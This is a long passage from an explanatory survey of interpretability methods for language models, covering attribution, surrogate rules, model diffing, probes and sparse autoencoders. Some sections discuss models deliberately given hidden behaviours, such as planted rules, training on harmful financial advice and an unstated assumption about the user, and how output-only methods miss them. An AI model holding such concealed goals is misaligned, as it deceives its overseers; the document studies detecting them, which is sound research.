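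*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Suppose a rule splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always give the same output, so the difference reflects only the order of multiplication. Deletion, which sets one input to zero and measures the drop in output, gives each input 24 in both networks.

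### Counterfactual edits and training examples

A counterfactual explanation is a text with a small edit that makes the model give it a different label. For example, removing "hot sausages" from the restaurant review turns the label negative. The developer supplies the original text and the desired label, and a program searches for the edit. The program can test each candidate by running the model, so it needs only the model's outputs, although gradients can speed up the search.

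Lyu and colleagues group word deletion with counterfactuals, since both change something and observe the result. Deletion fixes the change and measures its effect, while a counterfactual fixes the effect and looks for a change that produces it. Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by running the edited text, but many other edits might have worked too, and the reader sees only the one the search happened to return.

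An explanation can also point to training data. One approach finds the training reviews whose internal representations are closest to that of the new review. This requires access to both the network and the training set, and a close match may not have affected the output. Another approach considers a training example's influence, which is how the output would change if the developer removed that example and retrained the model. Retraining for every example is impractical, so researchers estimate influence, for instance from gradients. These estimates help find mislabelled examples, but people outside the company that trained a large language model usually can't compute them because they don't have the data.

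Counterfactual and example-based methods came relatively late to language processing. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) left them out of its survey because only a little early work on them existed.

### Why correct methods disagree about "not good"

Suppose a model gives the empty text a score of 0, "good" 2, "not" −1 and "not good" −2, where a score below zero means a negative review. How much did each word contribute to the −2?

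Deleting "good" raises the score from −2 to −1, so the deletion method gives "good" an attribution of −1. Deleting "not" raises the score from −2 to 2, so "not" gets −4. Adding "good" raises the score by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes after "good", so its Shapley value is −2.5.

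For LIME, suppose each missing word halves the weight of a copy. The four texts then have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best-fitting sum gives "good" a coefficient of 0 and "not" a coefficient of −3.

| Method | "good" | "not" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −1 | −4 | How much of the present score would disappear with this word? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −2.5 | What is this word's fair share of the total? |
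| LIME | 0 | −3 | What weight does this word have in the sum that best fits similar texts? |

Depending on the calculation, "good" counts against the review, in its favour or not at all, and all three calculations are correct. The two words score 2 and −1 on their own, which adds up to 1, but together they score −2. The difference of −3 comes from combining them. Deletion assigns all of it to each word, so its scores add up to −5, while Shapley values assign half to each word, so they add up to −2.

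LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width σ, which controls how much weight the altered copies get. If all four texts had the same weight, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values. As the weight of the altered copies shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach the deletion scores. Changing σ can therefore change the sign of the coefficient for "good".

Gradient methods follow the same pattern if the network's score is 2g − n − 3gn, where g for "good" and n for "not" run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The gradient at "not good" is −1 for "good" and −4 for "not", while integrated gradients give 0.5 and −2.5. The smallest counterfactual edit is to delete "not", because deleting "good" leaves the review negative.

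Someone who wants to know which word to change should use deletion or a counterfactual. Shapley values are better for someone who needs word scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. A method has to score "not" and "good" together to explain that "not" reverses "good".

### Measured disagreement in language models

You et al. compared several explanation methods against deletion on BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained to classify film reviews. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation that also passes relevance through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as constants. On short reviews, the correlation with deletion was −0.05 for integrated gradients, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.00 for integrated gradients and 0.25 and 0.26 for the two versions of relevance propagation.

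Deletion is also an imperfect standard. In another test, the researchers removed words one after another, first from most to least important and then in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the outputs were. A good ranking should give a large gap. On the longer reviews, deletion scored 3.14, AttnLRP 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. A long review often makes the same point several times, so removing any single word probably changes too little for deletion to rank the words well.

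In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used grammar to test explanation methods. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb's form should depend on "keys". For about 29,000 natural sentences, they used each method to explain why the model ranked one form of the verb above the other, then checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted only sentences for which the model ranked the right form higher.

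| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions back through attention only | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Size of gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

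The best method varies between model families, and the researchers could not say why. Gradient size ties for first on BERT but does barely better than chance on Llama. A method that works well on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next. The test also assumes that the model uses the subject to choose the right verb. If the model used some other clue, a faithful explanation would get a lower score.

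An attribution method can break its mathematical guarantee and still produce a useful ranking, so such guarantees don't settle which method to trust. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The scores should add up to the change in output, but they don't because the choice of sub-networks switches abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input. With 200 steps along the path, the median discrepancy was 47% of the change in output, or 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed. The rankings still beat random ones for 91% of the tokens in a deletion test.

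### Explaining generated text

A classifier gives one label, but a language model's reply can contain dozens of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text means little unless it specifies which output it explains, which score measures that output, what stays fixed, how the model generates text and which tokens can receive credit.

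When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the explanation for "noir" depends on which tokens can receive credit. If every earlier token can, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning came from.

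In 120 short question-answering tasks, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. When Nguyen restricted attribution to the prompt, only about 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same. Even switching between a token's probability and its log probability changed more than half of the top five. These figures come from one attribution method and from answers of at most 16 tokens.

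The choice of which inputs receive credit matters when a summary contains an invented fact. If most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary, a developer might conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. To find out what in the document led to the invented fact, the developer has to keep the earlier words fixed and give credit only to the document.

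A prompt can also affect the answer indirectly. A sentence in the prompt may lead the model to write an intermediate step, which may then determine the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises methods that miss these indirect effects because they add up only the direct effects of the prompt on each generated token. It proposes linking each generated token to everything before it in a graph, and then tracing all the paths back to the prompt.

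Another problem is that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees for Shapley values assume a deterministic model, and show that whether they still hold depends on the implementation. One way to avoid the problem is to measure how each altered prompt changes the probability of the original answer, instead of generating a new answer each time. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

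Long inputs also increase the computation needed. Deleting tokens one at a time from a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 extra runs, each on a long text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that integrated gradients, which need repeated passes, take too much computation to be practical at a trillion parameters. It also notes that someone has to decide whether to score tokens, sentences or whole documents. Scoring larger units takes less computation but gives less detail about which parts of the text mattered.

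### Tracing a claim to a retrieved passage

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. A reader may then want to know which passage a claim came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds passages that support the claim, while contributive attribution finds passages that caused the model to make it. If the model misread a passage, there may be no passage that supports the claim, but contributive attribution should still find the one it misread.

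ContextCite applies LIME's idea to sentences to look for those that caused a claim. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents and records how likely the model would be to produce the original claim each time, given the answer up to that point. It converts these probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and uses Lasso to fit them as a weighted sum over the sentences. Each sentence's weight is its score. The method needs few runs because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, compared with 98 for deleting each sentence in turn. The method works with any language model whose token probabilities are available.

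A system that answers thousands of questions a day needs a method that takes less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up deletion by working through the text hierarchically and using a smaller model in place of the large one, with some loss of faithfulness. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that does most of its computation in advance. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and a simple average of these weights can be a poor guide to what influenced the output. In a report of an American football game, for example, one head focused on the lengths of the field goals that the answer mentioned, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words.

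AT2 deletes parts of the text in a set of training examples and learns how much to rely on each attention head to predict the effects on the model's output. To explain a new answer, it only combines attention weights that the model has already computed. It performed about as well as methods that need many deletions for every answer, and was several times more efficient. It can also trace an answer to sentences in the reasoning that the model wrote beforehand.

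Another option is to attribute the answer to its sources while the model writes it. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) gives each document an identifier and uses the model's raw scores for those identifiers, token by token, to work out which documents each statement draws on.

Methods that score a passage by how much the answer changes when it is removed have trouble with facts the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

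One study tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods by comparing how each ranked the passages before and after the model was trained further. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The study also built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the additional training material and three from elsewhere. The methods' scores could not reliably separate the two kinds of passage.

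Trinh and colleagues treat the change in ranking as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well as before. But under the contributive definition, the score ought to fall once the model no longer needs the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that an answer from the model's own knowledge should not be attributed to any part of the documents. The two groups disagree partly because they ask different questions, whether a passage supports the answer and whether the model needed it. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already had the information, so a system should not discard evidence because of a low score alone.

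### The next input

Deletion correctly gives "good" a score of −1 in "not good" and 2 in the one-word review "good". Someone who had seen only the explanation for "not good" would get even the sign of the second score wrong, although the model hadn't changed and the explanation was accurate.

Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about LIME, that words that matter to one output may not matter to the model in general, and vice versa. In their newsgroup example, LIME showed that "Posting" affected the label of one post, but they needed a count across the training data to show how widespread the problem was.

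## Describing the behaviour of a whole model

A global explanation should help a reader predict what a model will do with untested texts. Developers can produce one largely without examining the model's internals, by first running the model on many texts. They can then train a readable model to imitate it, collect local explanations, or have another language model describe the pattern in its behaviour.

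### Surrogate trees

To build a surrogate for a whole model, a developer trains it on the labels that the model gives to a large set of texts. The correct labels play no part, so a good surrogate also reproduces the model's mistakes. The simplest measure of fidelity is a proportion, taken over texts that the surrogate has not seen:

fidelity = texts on which surrogate and model give the same label ÷ all texts

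Decision trees are a common choice because a reader can follow a series of yes-or-no tests from the top of the tree to a label. In their 2019 comparison of explanation methods, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built one tree per label for several convolutional networks of the same design. Some networks labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the others sorted abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, into computer science, mathematics and physics. The fidelity figures are macro-F1 scores, which balance misses and false alarms for each label and then average over the labels.

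| Network | Nodes per tree | Depth of trees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fully trained | 5,535 and 5,537 | 38 and 45 | 0.85 |
| Amazon, stopped after one pass through the data | 6,369 and 6,405 | 40 | 0.82 |
| arXiv, fully trained | 325, 363 and 565 | 24 and 25 | 0.89 |
| arXiv, trained on one subtopic per subject | 107, 237 and 263 | 17 to 29 | 0.84 |

A patient reader could perhaps study a tree with 325 nodes, but not one with 5,500, and even the larger trees often fail to match the network's output. Describing the whole model took about ten times as many nodes for the reviews as for the abstracts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think individual keywords are probably enough to sort the abstracts, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points. They report only one size of tree for each label, so the figures don't show how much fidelity a 50-node tree would lose.

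The trees are also harder to read than you would expect from their node counts. Each node tests the value of one of the network's 150 filters, such as whether it is above 0.25, rather than whether a word occurs. The tree imitates only the network's last layers, and the reader has to find out separately which phrases trigger each filter.

### Fidelity on the model's mistakes

Surrogates can be shorter if they use better variables. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on six two-label tasks, such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm, and fitted short rules to their outputs. Each variable in a rule is a word that a readout finds in the classifier's internal states, so the variable "worse" can be on even if the text doesn't contain that word. Rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables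 reproduced 88.8%.

Rules that used only the words in the text did worse. On the five tasks with enough words for a comparison, rules using 32 words had a fidelity of 74.6%, compared with 80.4% for a single internal variable. A description of a deep classifier made purely from outside may therefore lack the right vocabulary, however many words it uses.

A rule and a classifier can agree because both are usually right, so a fidelity of 88.8% does not by itself show that the rules imitate the classifier. Gao and colleagues found that the rules reproduced only 66.2% of the classifiers' decisions on 281 test texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly. The literal-word rules reproduced 50.9%, about the level of chance with two labels. The researchers then refitted the rules to the correct labels, using the same variables. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still matched 63.7%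 of the errors. Most of the fidelity thus came from features useful for the task, and fitting the rules to the classifier's decisions added little.

### Looking for a rule that someone planted

Researchers usually don't know the real rule behind a model's behaviour, so they cannot check whether a surrogate contains it. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by planting rules in five language models. Each model first rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common or how positive the topic was. When the model then had to explain a topic, a program added an instruction that depended on the topic's ratings. In the simplest case, the model had to explain each topic in a single sentence unless the topic was among the most common. Other instructions depended on two properties together, or applied only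 when a rating was 1, 3 or 5.

Sovrano then gave several methods the answers' ratings and measurements such as length, and checked whether the methods found the 14 planted rules. The decision trees had 648 to 1,058 rules each, but none exactly matched a planted rule. RuleFit, which takes rules from many trees and uses Lasso to keep the most predictive, ranked the correct rule first in 31% of cases on average. A new method, RuleSHAP, favours rules about properties with large Shapley values and ranked the correct rule first in 57% of cases. It still produced 943 to 2,316 rules per model, so a reader who didn't know what to look for would depend heavily on the ranking.

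Exact recovery is a strict test, because a slightly different rule that picks out the same topics scores zero. Sovrano also measured how well the top-ranked rules identified the affected topics, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75, so the two methods predict which topics the instruction affects about equally well. RuleSHAP's advantage in exact recovery matters to someone who wants to know what the instruction was.

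### Choosing a few local explanations

A reader can also look at local explanations of several well-chosen texts. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a selection method called submodular pick, or SP-LIME when LIME supplies the explanations. A program explains every text in a collection and gives each word j an importance:

I(j) = √(sum over all texts i of |W(i, j)|)

Here W(i, j) is the weight of word j in the explanation of text i. The coverage of a selection V is the total importance of the words that its explanations contain:

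c(V) = sum of I(j) over every word j with a non-zero weight in at least one text in V

If the reader has time for B texts, the program should choose the set of B texts with the highest coverage. Finding that set is computationally hard, so the program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most. This greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

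Suppose the collection has three restaurant reviews, LIME has given four words the weights below, and the reader has time for two reviews.

| Review | cheap | delicious | slow | sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cheap and delicious" | +0.40 | +0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "Cheap, sticky tables" | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 3. "Slow service" | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Importance** | √1.00 = 1.0 | √0.36 = 0.6 | √0.25 = 0.5 | √0.16 = 0.4 |

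On its own, review 1 has a coverage of 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, review 2 has 1.4 and review 3 has 0.5, so the program picks review 1. Since "cheap" is now covered, review 2 would add only 0.4, for "sticky". Review 3 would add 0.5, so the program picks it next. The final coverage is 2.1 out of a possible 2.5.

No other pair of reviews covers more, but the reader never sees the largest weight in the table. In review 2, "cheap" counts strongly against the restaurant, but someone who reads only reviews 1 and 3 will think the classifier treats it as praise. The importance formula ignores signs, and coverage counts a word only once. Treating positive and negative uses of "cheap" as two separate columns would make the program pick reviews 1 and 2, though the reader would then miss "slow". Submodular pick also misses anything the local explanations leave out and any kind of text that isn't in the collection.

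Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with a simulated user who had to choose the better of two classifiers. The two had almost the same accuracy on validation data, but differed by at least five percentage points on test data because of misleading artificial features. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations. It chose correctly more often when submodular pick selected the texts than when they were selected at random, especially if it saw only a few. Because the simulated user was certain to recognise the misleading features, the test shows that the method reveals more of them, but not that a person would notice them.

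### When local explanations add up

Averaging uses every local explanation, but it can produce a statement that isn't true of any text. In the earlier example, deletion gave "good" a score of 2 in the review "good" and −1 in "not good". If the two reviews are equally common, the average is 0.5, which suggests that "good" always helps a little. Averaging the absolute scores gives 1.5, which shows that the word matters but not in which direction. Neither average shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

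Sovrano's experiment had the same limitation. Averaged Shapley values scored 0.42 out of 1 for ranking a relevant property first on the GPT models, and 0.33 on the Llama models. But a ranking of properties cannot express a rule such as "if the topic is uncommon and positive, write several paragraphs", even when both properties rank near the top.

In the shallow restaurant classifier, local explanations can be combined into a description of the whole model because each pattern has the same weight in every review. In a deep network, a global statement about a feature is sound only if the feature has much the same effect in every context, or if the statement includes the condition that changes the effect. For example, "good" raises the score unless "not" comes before it. The texts chosen for explanation must also resemble those the model will process in use.

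A description of a whole model should let readers predict what the model does with new texts. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", a developer could delete the word from every new post that contains it and count how many labels change. The count could understate how often the classifier relies on the word, because other words in the post headers may be enough to produce the same label.

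### Classes and groups of errors

An average hides less if it covers a narrower group, such as all the texts with one label. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers label by label, using concepts extracted from the classifiers' internal activations. It measures a concept's importance for a label by the highest value the concept reached on any training text given that label. A concept that decides one unusual text can therefore rank as high as one that decides thousands. An average would almost hide the unusual text, so readers need to know whether a class-level explanation reports a maximum or an average.

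A developer could explain a group of errors, such as negative reviews that a classifier labels positive, by comparing their attributions with those of negative reviews it labels correctly. The comparison is necessary because a word like "food" may score highly in both groups, in which case it doesn't explain the errors. The same approach works for a subpopulation, such as reviews by people writing in a second language.

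*EvalTree* (2025) describes a way to group benchmark questions without choosing the groups in advance. A language model describes in words the capability each question tests, and a program sorts the questions into a tree of ever narrower groups. The language model then writes a description of each group, and the developer can see how well the model under test performs on it. This might reveal that a model with a good overall score is weak at one kind of question, but it doesn't explain the cause.

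A search through many small groups will also find some apparent weaknesses that are due to chance. If a model gets 10% of all questions wrong at random, about four in every hundred groups of 20 questions will have an error rate of 25% or more. A developer should therefore use new questions to retest any group that looks weak.

### Descriptions written by another language model

Descriptions in ordinary language can cover behaviour that is hard to capture in a list of words or features. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models describe their own behaviour, they mostly describe AI assistants in general. A second model can write the description instead, and researchers can then test it on new outputs without relying on the first model's account of itself.

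Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used local explanations to describe a whole model's behaviour in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. They studied two language models that judge whether a text is harmful. For each judgement, another language model proposed reasons for and against, LIME identified the words that had influenced the judgement, and a further check removed reasons that those words didn't support. One judge wrongly called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful. The explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the cooking context. A program then merged similar reasons into broader ones and turned them into a set of rules.

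Across seven datasets, the rules matched 71% to 98% of one judge's decisions and 57% to 97% of the other's. These percentages can hide large differences between methods. On one dataset, the new rules and an older method based on single words both matched 73% of a judge's decisions, but their F1 scores for fidelity were 0.70 and 0.16. The older method must have missed most of the texts that the judge labelled harmful and matched its decisions mainly on the harmless ones.

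Gajcin et al. also asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts. Those who saw the new rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw the word-based rules 58%, but the difference was not significant. Every group had an explanation, so the study can't show whether either set of rules helped. The researchers concluded that people had struggled to understand the new rules.

Testing descriptions on people takes time, so *ConSim* uses a language model as a simulated reader. This model receives the task, the global explanation and sometimes examples of the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for new texts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with this test. Given only the task and label names, the simulated reader scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations usually changed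 the score little. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. The simulated reader was evidently making many of the same mistakes as the classifier without being given any information about it.

Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" stops the reader from solving the task directly, but an explanation can still score well just by revealing the names. An explanation that only linked each numbered class to its real name scored higher than every genuine method. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues recommend including it as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. On those errors, as with the rules in *J-Miner*, a description of the task is less likely to be mistaken for a description of the model.

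Another approach is to write the rules first. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses plain-language rules both as the prompt for a classifier and as its global explanation. The reader can see exactly what rules the model was given, but someone still has to check whether it follows them.

### Measuring whether a description is true

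A description of a language model's general behaviour is easier to test if it compares two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group in a sentence, such as "Provides short and concise answers". For 500 new prompts, a language model acting as a judge then decided which answer, if either, fitted the sentence better. This gives two measures:

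frequency = prompts where the description applies to one of the answers ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it applies to the predicted model's answer ÷ prompts where it applies

One of the models had extra training on risky financial advice. The description that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Someone who read 20 of its answers at random would have an even chance of seeing no harmful advice. But someone who read the description without the frequency might think the model gives harmful advice most of the time.

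Combining the two measures into one score would hide this distinction. Kempf and colleagues show that a difference found in 10% of answers and always attributed to the right model can get the same score as one found in every answer but attributed correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A safety team would probably care much more about the first difference.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions and judged them, so it could have made the same mistake twice. Direct counts are better evidence where they are possible. The model trained on risky advice also gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the newer one used more tables, according to the descriptions. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

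A third comparison used a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The descriptions correctly reported two side effects of the training, shorter answers and more factual errors, but not the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so no method that sees only the outputs could have found it there. They think that someone with access to the model's internals plausibly could have.

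## Reading the internal features of deep networks

Kempf and colleagues' third model had an unstated assumption that its user was a woman. If this assumption influenced the model's answers, some of the numbers inside the network must have depended on it. Depth makes those numbers hard to read, because a deep network has no weight for "delicious" or "overpriced" that a reader could look up. But its layers compute intermediate features, which researchers can try to find, label and alter.

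### From a phrase filter to a neuron

The filters of a convolutional text classifier are fairly easy to read. Suppose a filter covers two words, and each word's vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for praise. "Not" is (1, 0), "good" is (0, 1) and "very" is (0, 0). The filter adds the first word's negation to the second word's praise and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for "not good" and 0 for "very good". Its output is positive only when praise follows a negation, a combination that separate scores for "not" and "good" cannot express.

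Real word vectors have many more numbers, and the numbers have no names. A developer therefore labels a filter by running the network on many texts and listing the phrases that give the filter its highest values. This label is fairly reliable because the filter covers only a few words at a time and the network keeps only the filter's highest value in each text, so one phrase accounts for everything the filter contributes for that text.

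Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, hold a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Attention keeps adding information from earlier tokens, so an activation at a full stop can depend on anything in the preceding page. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several cases in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku kept important information at line breaks and punctuation marks.

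Single neurons may also respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons could represent three topics as (1, 0) for food, (0, 1) for price and (1, 1) for service. The first neuron is active for both food and service, so only the pair of values identifies the topic.

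Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this explanation. In one 2023 project, raters could form no hypothesis about the median neuron of a small language model. In another, an automated method found only about 1.7% of a different model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata blames such results on weak tools and, for an early image network, on faults in its design. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he found that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, though he notes that the figure depends on how many weak responses one counts.

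If he is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with features from such a second network, and the features did much better on all their measures. Both findings could be true, since neurons may be more readable than researchers thought, and trained features may be even more readable.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. To look for the hidden assumption about women, a developer could collect conversations in which the user is clearly a woman or clearly a man, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the user's gender from them. This regression has the same form as the one that labelled the sausage review, but with a weight for each activation instead of each pattern.

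If the probe works on new conversations of the same kind, the developer can apply it to conversations that give no hint of the user's gender. If it nearly always predicts "woman" for these, that would be a reason to investigate.

A probe applies the same weights to every text, so its explanation is global. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classifies probing as global and post-hoc, and as a way to explain the link between a model's input and its internal state. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it to produce its output. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with gender in the examples, such as the topic of conversation. One test is to shift the activations in the direction of the probe's weights and see whether the model's answers change.

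### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features without a list of concepts to search for. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and the decoder rebuilds h by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. In one common form, training minimises:

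loss = ‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × sum over features of (value × length of the feature's direction)

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. The developer chooses λ, which sets the balance between them.

The two-neuron example shows the effect of the second term. Suppose a review discusses both food and price, so the activations are (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with "food" and "price", at a penalty of 2λ, or with "service" alone, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours "service", although the review never mentions it. Such exact collisions should be rarer with thousands of neurons, but a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the features match the concepts in the text.

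Ameisen and colleagues used a related design, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace a transformer's multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token position separately. A transcoder predicts their output instead of copying the activations it receives, and in the cross-layer version a feature can contribute to every later layer. The researchers trained transcoders on a small research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

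| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Errors in one layer feed into the next. When the researchers replaced the small model's perceptrons with features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is only a rough guide to the original.

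### What a feature's label claims

After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To label it, a researcher usually reads texts in which it is active and may also look at which output tokens it makes more likely. Features that respond to a particular word, or make one more likely, are the easiest to label. Those in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by an automated system but generally found human labels more reliable. A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), trains a language model to write a label from the feature's direction alone.

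A feature's label is a global claim, because it covers when the feature will be active in any text. Researchers can seldom check every possible input, but two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems. When Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels against all of them, they found numerous mistakes. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but it had looked like a detector for sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed its activations in the examples. If it did detect such sums, it would also be active for 7 + 8.

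Labels for ordinary language are probably worse, as the researchers suspect. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Many features promoted the word, but each did so in only some of the contexts, so someone who labelled one of them "say *during*" would be wrong about the other contexts. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by splitting features more finely. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that the general one covers something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

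*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that even a label that performs well may fail when the data change. The top examples for a feature come from the texts the researchers used, so the labels for a model that processes medical records need to be checked again on medical records.

### Features or probes?

A company that wants to detect harmful requests and has plenty of labelled examples could train a probe on the raw activations or look for a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to such requests. The probe has the advantage of learning from the company's labels and using everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If harmful requests activate forty narrow features instead of one broad one, a company using the autoencoder would also have to find and combine all forty.

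Features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simpler tools such as probes can test a hypothesis, but that thinking of the right one is often the hardest part. They report that many of their findings surprised them, though they did not write down their predictions beforehand.

Practical results have disappointed some researchers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a post that sparse autoencoders gave negative results on practical downstream tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) then described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards methods that solve specific problems. Work on sparse autoencoders continues. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

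### Tracing one output through features

A list of labelled features does not explain why a model gave a particular answer. An attribution graph tries to do this by showing which features affected which others on the way to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and replace the output of its perceptrons with the transcoder's features.
2. Add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the real values and the reconstructed ones, and fix the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt. The result now gives exactly the original output.
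3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on each later one, as the feature's value times the weight of the connection between them.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output.
5. Label the remaining features and put similar ones into groups.

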